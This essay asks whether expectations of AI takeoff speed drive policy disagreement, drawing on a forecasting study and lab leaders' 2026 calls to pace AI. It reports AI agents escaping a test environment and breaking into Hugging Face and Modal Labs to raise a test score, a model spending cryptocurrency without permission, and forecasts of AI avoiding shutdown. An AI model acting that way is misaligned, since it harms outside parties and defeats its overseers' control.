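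Some people on the radical left share this worry and want AI to advance and spread quickly so that today's most powerful people and companies have less time to make their position permanent.

Others oppose banning technology on principle and accept that catastrophes may follow, so no forecast would change their minds. The same is true of people who value growth or intelligence for its own sake, including a small group who would be content for AI to replace humanity.

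These are probably minority positions. Most people who want faster AI don't call themselves accelerationists and just think the danger is small and the benefits are large. Some of them think the danger is small because they expect slow change. Others share Andreessen's view that AI is a tool and can't want anything. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to ask people what they would believe if AI moved faster.

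### The closest thing to a measurement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, a method in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

The study had 22 participants. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recruited mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and held regular video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant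 spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Some concerned participants became less worried because governments and the public began to take AI seriously after GPT-4's release, not because of anything the sceptics told them. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

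#### Scoring a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how dangerous AI would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much closer two people should expect their views of the danger to be once they knew the answer.

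Their best question was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one pair, a sceptic given the name Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant given the name Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If they didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts to give the finding a 22% chance, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. On the logarithmic scale they used to measure disagreement, the expected reduction is 5.35%, and most of it comes from Yael's lower estimate if testers don't find these abilities.

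The table gives the results for this question and seven others. Each pair of figures shows the median concerned participant first and the median sceptic second. A minus sign means the answer would leave a typical pair of participants further apart.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 5.4% |
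| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.1% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 1.6% |
| The compute needed to match the best AI in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 1.4% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 0.1% |
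| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | −1.6% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a single year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | −5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | −10.3% |

The third and fourth questions come closest to asking about a sudden takeoff, and each would close less of the gap than a question about war. Among all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, those two questions were the most useful for only ten, while the question about METR was the most useful for 49.

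These percentages don't measure how much of the dispute is explained by takeoff speed. An event that both sides consider unlikely can't narrow their disagreement much on average, even if they would agree completely once it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask what people would think if several of these events happened together.

The third column gives the strongest evidence that speed is not the main disagreement. If the sceptics were calm because they expected gradual progress, they should become alarmed when told to assume a jump, but their estimates rose very little. A sceptic who puts the total risk at 0.1%, and the chance of a 100-fold jump in a month at 2%, could consistently put the risk at up to 5% if the jump happened, because 2% of 5% is 0.1%. The median sceptic put it at 0.3%. The two groups' odds differ about 330-fold at first, and about 160-fold when both assume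 the jump.

The result is fragile, though, partly because participants spent about ten minutes on most of these questions. On a question about AI causing two deadly incidents, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk was 37% after ten minutes, but 17% when they were asked to spend an hour on a similar version. A sceptic asked to imagine a jump may also picture a harmless one.

#### Four hundred years apart

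Longer-term forecasts in the same study give the speed explanation more support. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

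The sceptics therefore expected a very gradual takeoff, with centuries between AI that can do nearly all thinking work and AI that runs the world. They expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies would choose not to use some systems widely. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement, one of which is how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field. One sceptic said his estimate of the danger would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

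Over a thousand years, the two groups nearly agreed. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%. They disagreed mostly about the date:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
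| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

This supports the speed explanation less than it first appears to. The sceptics expected centuries of gradual progress, with plenty of time to fix faults, but still put the chance of a bad outcome at 30%. They seem to think that slow progress mostly delays the danger rather than removing it.

The other three sources of disagreement were how often AIs would develop goals that lead them to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last depends partly on takeoff speed, since governments respond better when they have time. The concerned participants also gave weight to multi-step theories, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations and assumed that the world usually changes slowly.

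#### What the study can't settle

None of the sceptics took part as an accelerationist. Several found their estimates of the danger worryingly high, and one said that sceptics like him would consider a 1% risk high. Another participant thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response, since both were "too damn high". People can therefore disagree widely about the danger and still want similar policies, which the speed explanation doesn't account for. A similar study with members of e/acc might well find the reverse, since some of them could accept a much higher risk and still oppose a slowdown.

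No later study appears to have repeated the exercise with accelerationists. The researchers' journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), has a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* checked forecasts from the earlier tournament that the project grew out of. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and both underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists in 2030, but it did so in 2025. Since neither group predicted the near future better, the record so far gives little reason to prefer one group's view of the risk.

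### Do people choose a speed to suit their politics?

People's policy preferences may also shape their beliefs about takeoff speed. Someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to believe that takeoff will be gradual, and someone who wants a pause has a motive to believe that it will be sudden. The two views would then go together even if nobody had chosen a policy because of their beliefs about speed.

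There are some signs of this. Verdon said he started the Beff Jezos account by taking the position furthest from the prevailing one, whatever his own views. Arguments he found afterwards, including any about speed, can't have been his reason for choosing it. In the 2023 study, each group's most informative question, among those due to be answered by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not have changed their view at all if leading alignment researchers had become much less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, but they also say that motives other than finding the truth might affect what people believe about AI.

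The two groups also have different social circles. In the tournament before the study, 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has funded much of the work on AI risk.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the concerned group had more reason to be biased. If safety advocates are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by admitting a mistake. Accelerationists have more to lose than superforecasters, however, since Verdon, Andreessen and Barnett all have a financial interest in AI.

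Several people forecast a takeoff speed that doesn't help their case. Leahy, Christiano and Shapira all fear AI, but none of them now predicts an overnight jump. Such cases count against the idea that people pick forecasts only to suit their policies.

An experiment could test more directly whether politics shapes forecasts of takeoff speed. Researchers could tell half of a group that a sudden takeoff would strengthen the case for government control of AI, tell the other half that it would strengthen the case for scrapping regulations to beat China, and then ask everyone how likely a sudden takeoff is. Suppose accelerationists in the first half answered 10% and those in the second half answered 25%. Both halves answered the same question about AI, so the 15-point difference would come from politics. Safety advocates might show the opposite pattern.

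Surveys that follow the same people over several years could also show whether their forecasts of takeoff speed or their policy views change first. If forecasts shift just after a new law is proposed, with no news about what AI can do, politics is probably driving them. If people change their forecasts after a new model appears and their policy views some months later, the forecasts are probably driving the policy views.

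A third method gives both sides the same evidence and measures how much each changes its views. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) did this for political ideology in general, with 6,181 Americans in two preregistered studies. The links between ideology and unwillingness to update were very small. A version about AI could show both camps METR's time horizons and ask for new forecasts. If each side changed its forecasts only when the evidence supported the policy it prefers, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning.

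### Six positions

The table compares six people's views of speed with the policies they want. Christiano's and Hotz's views date from 2018 to 2023, and the others run up to 2026. Views of speed explain the most about the policy positions of Cotra and Barnett, who disagree with each other, and the least about those of Yudkowsky and Verdon, the best-known figures in their camps.

| Person | View of speed | Policy | Does the first support the second? |
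|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Expects a foom, but thinks a slower takeoff would be just as deadly | Halt development and put AI chips under international control | Hardly. He says his conclusion doesn't depend on a foom. |
| Paul Christiano | Gradual, but over only a few years | Companies stop when safety falls behind; a global pause if the world could agree on one | Partly. A few years is little time, but he also fears competition between AIs. |
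| Ajeya Cotra | Perhaps a year or less from automated AI research to superintelligence | Slow down enough for people to absorb each wave of change | Yes. She would worry much less if progress stayed near today's pace. |
| Matthew Barnett | A long period in which AIs cause trouble but can't win | No long pause; a short one only for a large cut in risk | Mostly. His argument about the lives a delay would cost is separate. |
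| George Hotz | Slow and predictable, with no superintelligence within ten years | No pause; a limit on the share of the world's compute that anyone may own | Partly. He would shut AI down at some point, but he also fears tyranny. |
| Guillaume Verdon | "One big exponential", with no overnight jump | Open-source AI and, for now, no regulation | Only a little. He relies mainly on growth, competition and fear of concentrated power. |

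## Did changed expectations about speed change anyone's policy?

The six positions above show which views go together, but not whether one causes the other. People whose expectations about speed changed offer some evidence on that. AI progress sped up in 2025 and 2026, which makes those years a rough natural experiment. If takeoff speed is the crux of the disagreement, people who came to expect faster change should have moved towards caution, and everyone else should have kept their positions.

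### Altman, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman's views are the easiest to follow because he has discussed takeoff speed in public for years. In 2023 he hoped AGI would come soon and be followed by a slow takeoff, and he thought starting early would help keep it slow by leaving little compute overhang. In January 2025 he said on Reddit that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. That June he wrote that the takeoff had started. He did not call for a slowdown either time.

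By July 2026 Sam Altman had begun to talk about slowing AI development. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its own model training. He then told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society would have time to protect itself against new abilities. In September he told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 12 September he publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief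 executive, Dario Amodei, that "we need to pace the frontier".

Altman therefore changed his forecast about eighteen months before he changed his policy, and he changed the policy within weeks of a serious incident. This timing seems to count against the speed explanation, but he had already written in 2023 that leading companies should slow down together at critical junctures, so he may have had a condition all along and decided in 2026 that events had met it. OpenAI's statement on a July letter from AI workers, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, fits this reading. The company wrote that at some point AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

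His latest argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI advances. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. If they are right, this holds whether such an AI takes six months or fifty years to arrive.

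Two other heads of AI companies endorsed Amodei's call on the same day as Altman, but neither mentioned takeoff speed. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, posted that the direction was correct "for meeting this critical moment". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. But he had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he founded an AI company that same year. Because Musk backed a slowdown well before progress sped up, his 2026 endorsement is weak evidence that speed changed his mind.

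### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's two essays

OpenAI was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, all working at companies that build leading AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

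Someone who expects a gradual takeoff could sign the letter, since it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. The signers agreed to prepare now and decide later, as people should if their policy depends on a speed they can't yet predict. But nobody surveyed them before and after, so we can't tell from the letter how many had changed their forecasts.

Amodei signed it too, and his shift is better documented. Early in 2026 he described AI's progress as smooth and thought AI might be a year or two from building its successor by itself. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Around the same time, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

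In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet. The second reason therefore also depends partly on speed, because he would have worried less about the attack if he had expected that stronger swarm in ten years.

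He also explains that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them for signs of misalignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks developers can now learn a great deal from their models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the correction model, he is arguing that each attempt at a fix is now more likely to succeed, which makes a year's delay more valuable than it was in 2023 even if takeoff is no faster than he expected then.

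In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still opposes halting AI development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states would build AI first. He proposes that American law include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models.

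### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is the most concrete of these ideas. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reprints the passage that describes it. A company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future leading models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment.

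Without a waiting period, a company can use a new model to help develop its successor the day training ends, and any unnoticed fault may carry over. During a waiting period, people and older models continue that research while developers and outside evaluators examine the new model. They could still use it for safety work, because the rule covers only research that makes AI more capable. If they find a fault in time, they can fix it before the model helps develop its successor.

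How often a waiting period would reveal a fault in time depends on how quickly people notice faults. OpenAI took 10 to 14 weeks to discover that a model had spent cryptocurrency without permission. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have ended at least eight weeks too soon to catch that fault. A 60-day wait would also have been too short, and even the longest proposed wait, 90 days, might have been.

Waits also add up over several generations. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop building superintelligence, supposes that people lose control after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. The table uses his arithmetic in the correction model, with 4 months for each correction and a 20% chance of success for each attempt.

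| Wait after each new model | Total delay over six generations | Chance of a fix if takeoff would last 6 months | Chance of a fix if it would last 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 59% |
| 14 days | 2.8 months | 36% | 67% |
| 60 days | 11.8 months | 59% | 79% |
| 90 days | 17.8 months | 67% | 83% |

These figures overstate the benefit of waiting, because research would continue during the waits and the real delays would be shorter. The overstatement is especially large in the 14-day row, where the total delay is less than one correction cycle and adds a whole attempt only because the model rounds to complete cycles. Still, the longer waits would help most in a short takeoff, as someone who thinks speed is the crux would expect.

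Amodei's own reasoning limits how long the waits can be. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Six waits of 60 days would use up that year, and six of 90 days would take about a year and a half. The most effective waits in the table would therefore require China to wait as well.

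### When a delay makes things worse

The correction model treats extra time as harmless, but Gan's model of pacing includes the danger it adds. Following Bostrom, Gan divides the danger from AI into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far AI advances, not on how long the advance takes. Spreading the same advance over more months adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so a delay in which nobody learns anything makes catastrophe more likely.

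Hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's main scenario, an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control, which corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. Suppose, for illustration, that half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard. Stretching takeoff to 30 months raises the state hazard from 0.69 to 1.16 and the total to 1.85, so the risk rises to 84%.

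Safety research can reverse this. If people use the extra year to halve the danger throughout takeoff, the risk falls to 60%. If they halve the danger twice, the risk falls to 37%, and if they halve it four times, to 11%.

The crucial number is therefore how long safety research takes to halve the danger, and nobody has measured it. In Gan's scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months if a company puts all its compute into safety research, so a full year allows about four halvings. That rate and the 75% both come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. A company that uses most of its compute to serve customers and build its next model would reduce the danger much less in the same year.

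In the strategy Gan studies most closely, a company puts all its compute into safety research for some months, then follows the development path it would have followed anyway. Because compute in the scenario quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for research that would have taken half of it, and can put the rest into safety. This cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the strategy to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two.

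A wait like Amodei's is one of the six rules that Gan compares. The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait, nine months. The rule controls which model a company may use for capabilities research but doesn't require it to put any compute into safety, so its value depends on what companies do with the time. Anthropic, for example, recently put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff to security work, and Amodei says they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That shows a company can use a delay productively, though the count doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, and security is only part of the problem.

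Accelerationists could use this model to make a better argument against a pause than the claim that takeoff will be gradual. If safety research is unproductive, a pause leads to deaths and brings no benefit, whether takeoff is gradual or sudden.

### The people who didn't move

David Sacks, who said in 2025 that the rapid takeoff had not happened, now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that suit the companies they regulate) or "an election-season psyop". He repeated the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei's November essay, arguing that large companies can absorb the cost of audits and evaluators but makers of small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about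 small models too, since people can download them and strip out the safeguards.

Sacks may well still expect slow progress, which would fit the speed explanation. But his stated objections, about cost, competition and China, would apply equally in a sudden takeoff. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected on similar grounds, writing that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him among critics who saw the call as a bid for market position.

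Verdon still opposed a pause in 2026, but he also still rejected the idea of an overnight jump, so his forecast may not have changed enough to show whether a different one would change his position. Hotz and Andreessen made their best-known arguments in 2023, before any of this evidence existed.

Some safety advocates didn't change their policy either, because they already wanted more than Amodei now proposes. Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, when the driver ought to stop, but after the November essay he decided that 85 would have been more accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and considers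 even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Both think AI is moving very fast, so they disagree about how likely developers are to make the risk acceptable. Shapira also kept his position, although he had gone from expecting a takeoff lasting hours to expecting one lasting years.

Washington changed its policy least. In mid-September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

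### Other reasons to call for a slowdown

The executives had other reasons to speak up in September. Days before Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of racing ahead recklessly. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and Senator Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Altman himself gave a reason related to reputation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported him saying that slowing down would have drawbacks but was worth it to maintain confidence in US companies.

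Competition could explain some of it too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Limits that slow everyone equally would help keep the leader in front. A waiting period, though, binds the company with the strongest new model first and gives its rivals time to catch up. This may be why Anthropic proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the race with other labs. Musk also had a commercial interest, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

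A coming stock listing is a more plausible motive for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company called for a pause earlier in the year, days after it confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. But OpenAI put off its own listing that autumn. Altman said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

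Several of these decisions were expensive. Anthropic delayed a model and paused general releases of its most advanced ones, while OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra in August. Companies that only wanted good publicity could have published the essays and done nothing more, so concern about safety was probably part of the reason. It is unclear whether that concern came from the speed of AI progress or from the Hugging Face attack, because the evidence for both arrived within about two months.

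The concern about AI risk that the three lab leaders already shared may matter more. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while Sacks and Verdon did not. In this small sample, faster progress changed the positions only of people who already thought AI could be catastrophic, which is roughly what the correction model predicts for people with intermediate estimates of the danger.

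None of these cases involves an accelerationist who came to expect a sudden takeoff, so they don't show whether that would change such a person's policy. Hotz would be the most informative accelerationist to ask, because his remark to Yudkowsky about when to shut AI down would make it hardest for him to keep the same policy if his forecast changed.
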